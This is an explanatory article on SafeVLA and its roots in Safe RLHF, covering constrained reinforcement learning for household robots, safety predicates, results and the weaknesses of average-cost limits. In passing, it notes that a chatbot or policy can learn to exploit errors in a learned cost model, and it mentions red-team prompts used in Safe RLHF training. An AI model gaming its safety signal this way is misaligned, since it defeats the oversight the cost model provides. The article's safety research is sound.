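# SafeVLA and the case for aligning robot models before deployment

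## What is SafeVLA, and what did it inherit from Safe RLHF?

SafeVLA is a method for training robots to carry out household instructions while limiting how often they break things, hit furniture or damage themselves. PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, released it in March 2025. The name comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a language instruction and output robot actions. SafeVLA further trains an existing VLA in simulated homes to complete its tasks while keeping the average number of unsafe events per attempt below a set limit.

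In a recording on the *SafeVLA* project page, a simulated robot running an ordinary VLA is told to navigate to a bowl and hold it. The robot pushes a cooler along the floor, gets caught while turning near a bathtub, and scatters billiard balls as it passes the surface they were lying on. When it finds the bowl, it bangs its arm into a drawer repeatedly while reaching out. It eventually picks up the bowl, so the field's usual measure, the success rate (the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task), counts this attempt the same as a careful one.

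Ordinary training does little to teach a robot to avoid the billiard balls. A robot's policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the robot has observed; in a VLA, the network itself is the policy. Most VLAs learn their policies through supervised learning on matched images, language and actions, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). Developers typically take a model that already handles pictures and text and adjust it until its outputs match recorded robot actions. When the recordings come from an expert, this is called imitation learning. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with SPOC, a VLA that learned from millions of frames of expert behaviour in computer-generated houses. An expert's run may well avoid the billiard balls, but nothing in the data marks that as more important than any other feature of the route.

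Reinforcement learning often follows as a second stage. The robot attempts tasks on its own and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In FLaRe, the main method Zhang and colleagues compare theirs with, the reward depends only on whether the robot completed the task, so the robot loses no reward for disturbing the billiard balls.

SafeVLA is by Borong Zhang, Yuhao Zhang, Jiaming Ji, Yingshan Lei, Juntao Dai, Yuanpei Chen and Yaodong Yang, who presented the final paper in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They ask, "How can safety constraints be explicitly integrated into VLAs?" They describe the result as the first algorithm to build explicit safety constraints into a VLA. The mathematics is much older, and several of them had already applied it to simpler robots and to chatbots.

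### A limit on cost and a price for exceeding it

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for measuring whether learning agents respect safety constraints. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed that researchers standardise on constrained reinforcement learning for such problems. In this approach, the agent receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost signal for doing harm.

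The Peking University group took up this line of work in 2023 with two papers, both with Jiaming Ji and Borong Zhang as joint first authors. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a software library with dozens of constrained-learning algorithms, because OpenAI's code offered only four and had not been maintained since its release. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the OpenAI environments with more robots and more realistic camera input, and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Some of these environments contain vases, a clear precursor of the household clutter in SafeVLA, and a robot that touches or displaces one incurs a cost.

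The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and a distribution of starting states;
- a reward for each step;
- one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold bᵢ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards and costs count for less.

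Write R(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π collects on average, and Cᵢ(π) for its average total of cost i. The task is then:

maximise R(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i

A robot that never moves satisfies the constraint because it breaks nothing, but it gets no reward. Among the policies that stay within the limits, the best is the one that gets the most done, with no bonus for being safer than the limits require.

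Neural networks learn by following the slope of a single quantity, and a hard limit has no convenient slope. The Lagrangian method gets around this by moving the limit into the objective, with a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, on each constraint:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −R(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ) ]

The expression is easiest to read as a game between two players. The first picks the policy to make the bracket small, and the second picks the multipliers to make it large. If the policy exceeds a limit, the second player can make the bracket arbitrarily large by raising that limit's multiplier. If the policy respects every limit, the second player can do no better than make the penalty terms zero, which leaves −R(π). The first player's best strategy is therefore to collect as much reward as possible while staying within the limits.

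In practice, the computer alternates small steps for each side, and the multiplier sets how heavily harm counts against reward. Suppose a shortcut gains a robot two units of reward but knocks over a vase, which adds one unit of cost. The shortcut is worth taking when the multiplier is 1 but not when it is 3. Training raises the multiplier while average cost is above the limit and lowers it once cost is below, so the designer only has to state how much harm is tolerable, not guess the right multiplier. Packt Hub's coverage of Safety Gym quotes OpenAI describing the approach: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

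However, the limit applies to an average, which matters a lot for robots. A policy that breaks no vases in nineteen attempts and twenty in the twentieth averages one per attempt, the same as a policy that breaks one every time, so a limit of one allows both.

### Safe RLHF

Chatbot developers face a similar conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a language model behave well. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal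 risks. Annotators who can give only one overall preference have to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and they may decide differently from one another.

Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, following a procedure that Ji, Liu and colleagues had developed for a public dataset in *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators first check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank the answers to each prompt separately on each measure. The larger version of the dataset contains 333,963 safety labels and more than 360,000 comparisons of each kind. Human judgements of harm are still noisy after this separation. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 82% of the time, but on the rankings only 61 to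 62% of the time, when chance would give about 50%.

Two networks learn from these data. The reward model R(y, x) scores the helpfulness of answer y to prompt x. Its training assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁, x) − R(y₂, x)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. Differences are enough for a reward, but a limit needs an absolute level. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model on the safety labels as well as the rankings, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below it.

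Dai and colleagues limited the average cost across answers, which turns the problem into a CMDP with one cost. They considered the more natural requirement, a cost of zero or less for every answer, too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. To add some margin, they lowered the limit on the average from 0 in the first of three training rounds to −3, well inside the safe region, in the later two. The algorithm raised or lowered the multiplier based on a moving average of the cost model's scores.

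Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and trains on the result. They tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 and above or 0.5 and below improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The experiment supports adjusting the weight during training. It is weaker evidence against fixed weights in general, because a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would express the same trade-off, and nobody tried the values between 1 and 2.

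Dai and colleagues also found evidence against blending helpfulness and safety at the annotation stage. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Researchers who spot-checked the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. Training with standard RLHF on the combined preferences made the model notably more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

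*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up whose authors include Borong Zhang, found a similar result. It fine-tuned three generations of the Alpaca language model on either combined or separate preferences. In the second generation, the model trained on separate preferences beat the model it started from on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% for the one trained on combined preferences. In the first generation, the figures were much closer, at 86.5% and 86.1%. Helpfulness improved in all three generations. However, the comparison can't separate the benefit of better labels from the benefit of the constraint, because the combined data went into ordinary RLHF and the separate data into Safe RLHF.

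The main experiment in *Safe RLHF* began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions and has had no particular safety training. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it readily produces both harmful and harmless answers. Each round had the same steps:

1. Assemble prompts. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses.
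2. Generate three to six different answers per prompt and send them to the annotators, a team of 70 selected from about 200 candidates.
3. Train a new reward model and a new cost model.
4. Fine-tune the language model under the cost limit.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% after the third round. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players from wins and losses, human judges put the final model 364 points above the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

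That is a large drop, but the original model was easy to improve on. The project's own crowdworkers judged the responses, and the prompts were based partly on the same 14 categories, so the 2.45% shows how well the model learned one definition of harm. The tests covered only single exchanges. Some responses were still harmful, which the method allowed because it limited only the average harm. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers.

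### From text to images, and back to robots

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that answer questions about pictures, and found training highly unstable. When a model stopped improving, they often could not tell whether the cause was the data, the settings or constrained optimisation itself. Labelling was also harder, because annotators looked at different parts of the same picture and reached different verdicts. The team responded by grading harm as minor, moderate or severe, and by adding what they call a budget bound, which is meant to steady the optimisation. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

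SafeVLA brings the method back to simulated robots, with a far larger network and a house full of objects instead of a few vases. Zhang and colleagues write that their training procedure draws inspiration from Safe RLHF. They train partly with OmniSafe, and their min-max objective has the same form as the one Safe RLHF uses for chatbots.

In Safe RLHF, the cost is a learned estimate of human opinion, given as one score at the end of each answer. SafeVLA instead uses written rules, which can register a violation at the step where it happens because the simulator tracks the position of every object. This avoids disagreement between annotators, but the measure of harm is only as good as the rules the designers thought to write.

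## How does SafeVLA turn physical safety into a training constraint?

In the final version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a four-part method called the integrated safety approach (ISA). They model safety by writing rules for what counts as unsafe, elicit unsafe behaviour in a wide variety of simulated homes, constrain the policy with reinforcement learning, and test the result. They took most of the method for constraining the policy from Safe RLHF, but had to work out the rules and hazards themselves.

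### The robot and its tasks

Training takes place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. The experts that SPOC had imitated there were planners that know the shortest path to each object, as Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues explain in *SPOC* (2023). Zhang and colleagues took three household tasks from that project and added safety rules, which gave them the Safety-CHORES benchmark:

- In Safety-ObjNav, the robot searches several rooms for an object and stops near it.
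- In Safety-PickUp, it starts in a fixed position and picks up an object already in view.
- In Safety-Fetch, it has to find the object and then pick it up.

An attempt that runs past 600 steps counts as a failure.

The robot has two colour cameras, each giving an image of 384 by 224 pixels. One points in the direction of travel and the other, at a right angle to it, covers the arm. The robot has no depth sensor or map. A pretrained text encoder turns the instruction into numbers, and a transformer (the network design behind most language models) combines these with the images. A second transformer then chooses the next action, using the last 100 steps as its memory. Each transformer has three layers, 512 units wide, with eight attention heads. By the usual calculation, that is roughly 20 million parameters, not counting the pretrained text and image encoders, so SPOC is much smaller than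 the seven-billion-parameter chatbot in Safe RLHF. Zhang and colleagues chose SPOC partly because it had already worked on a physical robot, with a success rate of 56%.

At each step the policy picks one of 20 actions. It can move the base 20 cm forwards or backwards, turn it 6° or 30° either way, move the arm 2 cm or 10 cm in either direction along two axes, or rotate the gripper 10° either way. The other four actions are to pick up, lower, mark a subtask as complete and end the attempt. Zhang and colleagues write that a robot interacting with people should limit its speed and torque, but none of the 20 actions lets this policy set a speed, force or torque.

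### Five kinds of unsafe event

A safety predicate is a written rule that classifies an action, or a sequence of actions, as either safe or unsafe. The final paper has five, and Zhang and colleagues' project page shows robots without safety training violating each one.

| Predicate | What counts as unsafe | Recorded example |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot gets stuck in a tight space and keeps hitting things | It jams itself in a narrow hallway while looking for a rolling pin |
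| Blind spot | It hits something outside its current view | A wall edge, and later a telescope, catches it on the way to a block |
| Fragile collection | It disturbs breakable things grouped together | It knocks over all the fragile items around a spray bottle while grasping the bottle |
| Critical point | It upsets an object that was already precarious | It knocks over a mailbox balanced on a rack, then drags it along |
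| Dangerous equipment | It touches something hazardous | It hits a pitchfork and drags it so that the tines jerk forward |

Contact is the easiest thing to check. At each step, the simulator lists the objects the robot is touching. The cost is 1 if any of them is on the designers' list of objects it must not touch, and 0 otherwise. The March 2025 version of the paper used this rule for collisions that would damage the robot, and the same check can detect contact with a pitchfork. That version also had a rule for disturbed objects, which compared each object's position and angle before and after the step and ignored changes below a fixed tolerance.

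A critical point is harder to detect, because the mailbox has not moved yet and its position alone doesn't show whether it is about to fall. SafeVLA therefore gives the object a small push in simulation, a test that would knock things over in a real home. If the object shifts or falls, it counts as precarious, and the robot incurs a cost for disturbing it.

Each violation has a cost of 1. When a predicate covers a sequence, such as repeated collisions in a corner, the method assigns the cost to the last step of the sequence. The total for one attempt is its cumulative cost.

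This is a crude measure of harm. Scraping a door frame counts as much as driving a pitchfork forward. Duration can also count for more than damage. If a contact rule is checked at every step, a robot pressed against a wall for ten steps adds ten to the total, while a robot that smashes a vase in a single step may add only one.

### Finding hazards in simulation

Training can only discourage unsafe behaviour that occurs during training, so Zhang and colleagues want training to produce a lot of it. They use 150,000 houses from ProcTHOR, a program that generates and furnishes floor plans, and cite more than 800,000 object models from the Objaverse collection. They split the houses ten to one between training and testing, so every test takes place in an unfamiliar house.

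The 800,000 figure seems to be the size of the whole Objaverse collection. The code that Zhang and colleagues released comes with setup instructions for downloading 39,664 object models. *RING*, which describes another robot policy trained in the same simulator, also reports 150,000 houses but only a little over 40,000 annotated objects. Forty thousand objects can still produce a lot of clutter, but they offer about a twentieth of the variety that 800,000 suggests.

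Zhang and colleagues argue that collecting enough examples of dangerous behaviour with real robots would be prohibitively expensive, and the scale of their training supports this. Training takes 15 million steps for navigation or pick-up and 25 million for fetch. Each attempt lasts at most 600 steps, so even the shorter run includes at least 25,000 attempts. The main reason to run so many is that some hazards are rare. If a robot encounters a precarious object in one attempt in a thousand, 25,000 attempts give it about 25 chances to learn from it.

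What is rare in generated houses differs from what is rare in real homes, though. One recording on the project page shows a robot running into a harpoon at the end of a path, an object few homes contain. Most homes contain people, but none of the five predicates covers them.

### The price of a violation

As in Safe RLHF, the ideal would be no violations in any attempt, but Zhang and colleagues limit the average instead. The limit, or cost threshold, is 20% of the cumulative cost at which FLaRe settles after training on the same task. For navigation, FLaRe settles at 12.356 violations per attempt, so the threshold is about 2.5. It is about 1.4 for pick-up and 8.7 for fetch.

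The threshold therefore reflects an improvement on a rival method, FLaRe, not how much damage a household would tolerate. It is loosest where FLaRe does the most harm. A robot could average more than eight violations per fetch attempt and still satisfy the constraint.

The policy learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses. The robot tries its tasks in 32 copies of the simulator at once, and the algorithm estimates how much more reward each action led to than the policy would average from that point, and how much more cost. These differences are the advantages, Aʳ for reward and Aᶜ for cost. Write ρ for an action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The losses are then:

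L_R = −E[min(ρAʳ, clip(ρ)Aʳ)]

L_C = −E[min(ρAᶜ, clip(ρ)Aᶜ)]

L = (L_R − λL_C) / (1 + λ)

E is an average over the collected data, and clip(ρ) holds ρ between 0.9 and 1.1. Training adjusts the network to lower L. Lowering L_R makes rewarding actions more likely, and because L_C enters with the opposite sign, costly actions become less likely. As the multiplier λ grows, dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates similar in size. It also makes the trade-off easy to read because reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ).

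After each policy update, the multiplier moves in proportion to the amount by which the average cumulative cost J_C exceeds the threshold b:

new λ = λ + α(J_C − b)

Here α is a step size. J_C is an undiscounted count of violations, so a violation at step 500 adds as much as one at step 5. The multiplier must not fall below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for doing damage. The code of OmniSafe (2023), the group's library, therefore resets any negative value to zero.

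Zhang and colleagues start the multiplier at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035. Suppose the threshold is 2.4 and the robot averages 12.4 violations per attempt, round numbers close to those for navigation. The excess is 10, so each update adds 0.035 × 10 = 0.35. If the cost stayed the same for three updates, the weights would change like this:

| Updates | λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
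| 0 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.351 | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 0.701 | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 1.051 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

At the start of training, harm counts for almost nothing, but three updates later it counts about as much as success. The multiplier falls more slowly than it rises. Cost can't fall below zero, so with this threshold an update can lower the multiplier by at most 0.035 × 2.4 = 0.084. Even if the robot then became perfectly safe, bringing the multiplier back to zero would take 13 updates, so a spell of bad behaviour keeps the penalty for harm high for some time.

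The multiplier's real steps may be smaller. A related library, documented in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, uses the same two constants but passes them to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Under Adam the multiplier in this example would rise by about 0.035 per update and take about 30 updates to reach 1. Zhang and colleagues give the plain rule and don't name an optimiser. The choice probably makes little difference here, because the 32 simulators each run for 128 steps between policy updates. A 15-million-step run therefore allows more than 3,600 updates, and the multiplier would become substantial early with or without Adam.

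Even when the multiplier is adjusted automatically, the designer still has to choose some constants, and these can matter a lot in Lagrangian methods generally. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page warns that a large starting value or step size can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones can lead it to violate the constraint. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also stresses how much these methods depend on the multiplier, and notes that there is limited evidence on how well automatic updates work.

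SafeVLA also uses only one multiplier. The mathematical framework allows a separate limit for each kind of harm, but Zhang and colleagues add up all the costs and limit the sum. A robot can therefore offset extra contact with dangerous equipment by bumping into fewer walls.

In the last part of the ISA, SafeVLA compares the trained policy with other methods in unfamiliar houses and tests it under changed colours, lighting and materials, and in extreme cases where the robot fails its task. The paper also examines how cost is distributed across attempts, since the constraint limits only the average cost.

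### Differences from Safe RLHF

SafeVLA uses the same combined loss as Safe RLHF, including the division by 1 + λ, but takes its costs straight from the simulator. Its policy therefore can't exploit a cost model's errors, whereas a chatbot can learn to produce answers that the cost model of Dai and colleagues wrongly scores as harmless.

SafeVLA usually registers a collision within a few actions of its cause, which makes it easier to link the cost to the actions responsible. When a language model gets a single score at the end of an answer, it is harder to tell which words led to that score. SafeVLA's reward is still a single signal for completing the task, so the robot gets much more precise feedback about harm than about progress.

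Dai and colleagues also update the multiplier by a different rule:

new ln λ = ln λ + αλJ_C

In their notation, J_C already has the limit subtracted. Updating the multiplier's logarithm changes the multiplier by a percentage and keeps it positive, but a very small multiplier hardly moves. With their later step size of 0.04 and an excess of 10, this rule would raise a multiplier of 0.001 by only 0.04%. They start the multiplier at 0.5 or 1, so harm has between a third and a half of the weight from the first update, whereas SafeVLA begins as almost pure task training and the penalty takes effect later.

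I think the most consequential difference is in what holds the model near its starting point.

Safe RLHF keeps the model close to its starting point in two ways. It applies a penalty to each token (a word or part of a word) that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy. Dai and colleagues split this penalty evenly between reward and cost. They also add a loss term that keeps training the model on its original instruction data. The loss that Zhang and colleagues give for SafeVLA has neither. Its clipping compares each policy with the one just before it, not with SPOC, so thousands of small steps can add up to a large change.

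As written, the clipping doesn't fully limit updates on the cost side either. For a rewarding action, the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, so the update stops raising ρ once it passes 1.1. For a costly action, training lowers ρ, and below 0.9 the smaller value is the unclipped one, so the update keeps lowering it. Safe RLHF's formula has the same feature, but its penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the change.

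SafeVLA relies on gentle training settings instead. *FLaRe* (2024) describes several that keep fine-tuning stable, including using a small learning rate and omitting the entropy bonus, a term that encourages the policy to act more randomly. SafeVLA also omits this bonus and uses a learning rate of 0.00002. These settings may be enough for a robot whose success the simulator can verify, but the policy could still lose abilities that neither the reward nor the cost measures, such as coping with real camera images. Zhang and colleagues take some reassurance from earlier work, including FLaRe, in which policies fine-tuned in simulation also worked on real robots.

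### Human values without human judgements

Zhang and colleagues say they aim to ensure that VLAs "align with human values", but nobody rates the robot's behaviour at any stage. The starting model, *SPOC*, uses "No human data", according to its project page, and the reward and costs applied afterwards are computed automatically.

Human values enter through the designers, who chose which five hazards to count, made every violation count equally, and set the acceptable amount at a fifth of FLaRe's total. This process is closer to writing an engineering specification than to alignment in the sense of Safe RLHF, where annotators at least compared the answers. That seems fine for much of what the rules cover, because hardly anyone wants a robot to break their dishes and a survey would add little.

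This approach works less well where the right behaviour depends on what someone wants. A person who asks a robot to clear a shelf, for example, wants the objects on it to move. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints apply throughout every task, whatever the instruction. They also say robots should avoid distressing the people around them, but no rule about contact or displacement can measure distress.

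Later projects have tried to estimate safety costs without hand-written rules. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score the safety of camera images against a rubric, with no manual cost labels. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a video model to predict an action's outcome and estimates future safety costs from the prediction. Both could cover harms that are hard to express as a rule about positions. But they also bring back a problem that SafeVLA had avoided, since a policy can learn to exploit mistakes in a network's cost estimates.

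## How much safer did the trained robot become?

In simulation, SafeVLA committed far fewer violations than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with, and completed at least as many tasks. The table shows each method's success rate and cumulative cost, averaged over attempts in unfamiliar houses.

| Method | Navigation: success | Cost | Pick-up: success | Cost | Fetch: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
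| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.854 | 92.8% | 0.372 | 63.7% | 8.084 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.356 | 91.2% | 7.076 | 60.5% | 43.364 |
| FLaRe with cost penalties | 75.0% | 4.755 | 91.8% | 7.496 | 45.0% | 18.190 |
| SPOC | 43.0% | 13.504 | 86.0% | 10.288 | 14.0% | 13.970 |

The SPOC row shows the version that uses the DINOv2 image encoder, one of several tested. The third row is FLaRe with a fixed penalty of 1 for each violation. That penalty reduced the cost in navigation and fetch but also lowered success, and it did not improve pick-up. This is a fairly weak test of fixed penalties, since a different penalty value might have worked better.

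### The headline figures

The abstract reports a improvement over FLaRe of 83.58% in safety and 3.85% in task performance. The safety figure compares total costs across the three tasks, which are 62.80 for FLaRe and 10.31 for SafeVLA. Fetch accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it has the most influence on the combined figure. SafeVLA reduced costs by 85% in navigation, 95% in pick-up and 81% in fetch.

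The 3.85% is a relative increase. Mean success rose from 0.780 to 0.810, or three percentage points, which is within sampling error. The tests had 200 navigation attempts, 171 pick-up attempts and 172 fetch attempts. A success rate p measured over n independent attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Combining the six variances, one for each of the two models on each of the three tasks, gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference in means, and a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to +7.6 points. SafeVLA's lead on pick-up is about three attempts out of 171.

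Based on the data, safety training probably didn't make the robot much less capable, though there isn't enough evidence to say it made the robot more capable. The first finding is arguably more important, because a developer might reject a safer robot that got much less done.

The large cut in violations came with no visible loss in performance, partly because collisions also get in the way of the task. In the robot-arm experiments of *SafeDojo*, removing the safety constraint lowered task success from 60% to 40% on the task used for that test. The researchers attribute the drop to risky shortcuts, which can block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target out of place.

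### How much of the cut was a choice?

The threshold was 20% of FLaRe's cost, so a headline cut of 83.58% is close to what the designers asked for. Zhang and colleagues also trained navigation policies with thresholds of 10% and 50%:

| Threshold, as share of FLaRe's cost | Allowed cost | Measured cost | Cut from FLaRe | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.162 | 91% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 2.47 | 1.854 | 85% | 86.5% |
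| 50% | 6.18 | 5.909 | 52% | 86.8% |

With a different threshold, the same method could have produced a headline figure of about 50% or 90%. The three runs show that designers can choose a limit and get a policy that stays within it. Tightening the limit from 50% to 20% reduced successes by less than one per 200 attempts. At 10%, the robot succeeded exactly as often as FLaRe with less than a tenth of the violations. The drop in success rate from 86.5% to 82.2% might be the start of a real trade-off, but with 200 attempts per policy it could also be chance.

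The fetch policy met its cost limit of about 8.67 in one table but not in another. The main results give it a cost of 8.084, while the table of tests with changed visuals gives 8.984 for the same policy under normal conditions.

The March 2025 version of the paper helps locate the error. It splits cost into collisions that could damage the robot and disturbances to other objects. Both tables list 7.93 for collisions, but one lists 0.154 for disturbances and the other 1.054, which looks like a copying mistake. The higher total may be right, because *ShieldVLA* also reports a fetch cost of 8.98 for SafeVLA. Using that total would lower the headline figure only slightly, to 82%.

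### What the robot stopped hitting

Corner and blind-spot collisions make up most of the cost in the final paper. Similarly, in the March version, collisions that could damage the robot account for 94% of FLaRe's summed cost and 96% of SafeVLA's. The headline result therefore mainly reflects the robot bumping into things less, and is much weaker evidence of how many household objects it avoids damaging.

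Object disturbances also fell less evenly. During navigation, they fell 53%, from 0.335 to 0.156 per attempt. A version of SPOC with no safety training averaged 0.191. On fetch, they fell 92% or 46%, depending on which of the two conflicting figures is correct.

FLaRe did better on dangerous equipment, averaging 0.020 violations per attempt against 0.065 for SafeVLA. If these averages cover roughly 200 attempts, they represent about 4 violations and 13. A robot caught against one pitchfork for a few steps could account for the gap, so the result doesn't show that the training made robots worse around hazardous objects. But it does illustrate a problem with limiting only the total across all kinds of violation. Ordinary bumps fell so much that the total hid an increase in a more serious kind of contact. The total also leaves out contact with people, because no predicate counts it.

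It is also unclear exactly what these totals count. The March version had two kinds of cost and the final version has five predicates, yet the totals in the main results match to three decimal places. The five predicates may sort the original events into finer categories. If they added new events, the totals should have changed.

### Tests under harder conditions

Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test houses, separately and then together. With all three changed, navigation success fell from 86.5% to 81.7% and the safety cost rose from 1.854 to 3.212. On fetch, success fell from 63.7% to 58.9% and the cost rose from 8.984 to 12.496. When only the colours changed, the cost on fetch was higher still, at 15.337.

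The paper's description of safety and performance as consistently maintained is too generous. The robot remained much safer than FLaRe was under normal conditions, but all four changes pushed navigation above the limit of 2.47 that the robot had met in the ordinary test. Meeting the limit in one set of houses doesn't ensure that the robot will meet it when the houses look different.

The final paper also includes tests with simplified scenes, garbled instructions and impossible tasks. The contrast was most striking on the impossible tasks, where the average cost was 2.20 for SafeVLA and 71.68 for FLaRe. Attempts last at most 600 steps, so FLaRe averaged at least one violation every nine steps. This matters because a robot in a real home will sometimes get requests it can't fulfil, such as fetching an object that isn't there. SafeVLA's low cost could mean that the robot kept searching carefully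 or that it ended the attempt early, and either would be preferable to FLaRe's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that SafeVLA's safety is independent of whether it succeeds. For FLaRe, the correlation between safety violations and success was −0.39, so attempts with more violations failed more often. For SafeVLA, it was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.0136. The researchers chose a 1% significance level, so they accepted the hypothesis of no correlation. They would have rejected it at the more common 5% level, and failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't establish that it is true. The correlation was weaker for SafeVLA, but the evidence suggests that its failures were still somewhat more dangerous than its successes.

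The paper also claims that SafeVLA eliminated attempts with a cost above 10. It applies this to "all test trajectories" without naming a task, but the claim almost certainly can't hold for fetch, where the mean cost was 8.084. When *ShieldVLA* tested SafeVLA on fetch, 34% of attempts succeeded with no violations. If a similar share of the original attempts had zero cost, the other 66% must have averaged more than 12 violations. The claim may be true of navigation, where the mean was much lower. The p-values in the correlation test also imply a sample of about 189 attempts, which is roughly the number for one task and far below the 543 for all three.

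The final paper adds a demonstration on a physical robot, using estimates of the objects' positions and orientations. It reports no success rate or violation count for this demonstration, which shows that the approach can run on hardware but not how often the robot would hit something.

### An average can hide a disaster

The main objection to SafeVLA's method is that a limit on average cost does not guarantee that any single attempt is safe. *ShieldVLA* makes this objection, arguing that the Lagrangian method enforces safety only "softly" and leaves occasional but critical violations.

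The average cost limits how many attempts can go badly. Since cost can't be negative, the share of attempts with a cost of 10 or more is at most the average divided by 10 (Markov's inequality). That limit is 18.5% for navigation and 81% for fetch. These limits offer very little assurance to someone with a robot in their kitchen, and they apply only while conditions resemble those of the test.

Safe RLHF faces the same objection. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theoretical guarantee for the Lagrangian method applies to an average over the policies produced during training. Developers deploy one network, usually the last, and averaging the parameters of a large model isn't practical. So even the guarantee about average cost may not apply to the deployed model.

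Pandit and colleagues instead propose a fixed penalty λ that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. This removes the need to average policies, but the proof applies only if training finds the best policy. The original objection still applies, because the penalty depends on average cost. They acknowledge this and argue that a constraint on every response would make optimisation brittle.

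Zhang and colleagues plan to consider measures other than mean cost. One option they mention is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of attempts. If a robot breaks twenty vases in one attempt out of twenty and none in the others, its mean cost is 1, but its average cost over the worst 5% of attempts is 20. A CVaR limit of 1 at that level would therefore rule out the robot's policy.

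CVaR would be an improvement for a robot whose worst failures are rare. But only a few attempts in each batch count towards the estimate, so it needs more data or gives a noisier signal. It is still an average over the bad attempts, so it can't guarantee that the next attempt will be safe. Zhang and colleagues accept that real robots will also need external protection, such as physical barriers or filters on their actions.

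### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* tries to train a robot to recognise when it is heading for trouble. Its method comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that asks whether a safe course of action still exists from a given state. A network called the safety critic learns a value Q for each state s and action a:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]}

Here ℓ is the safety margin, which is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. The discount factor is γ, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action and E averages over possible next states. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards or costs. This equation instead takes a minimum, which depends on the worst moment ahead, so a long stretch of safe driving can't make up for a crash at the end.

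The policy trains only on task reward when the critic's value is above a set threshold, and only on getting back to safety when it is below. SafeVLA, by contrast, applies its trade-off between reward and cost everywhere, even in an empty corridor.

*ShieldVLA* compares the two methods in five simulated environments. It counts a task as successful only if the robot finishes it with no violations, which is a stricter measure than the one in the original SafeVLA results.

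| Environment | SafeVLA: clean success | Cost | ShieldVLA: clean success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

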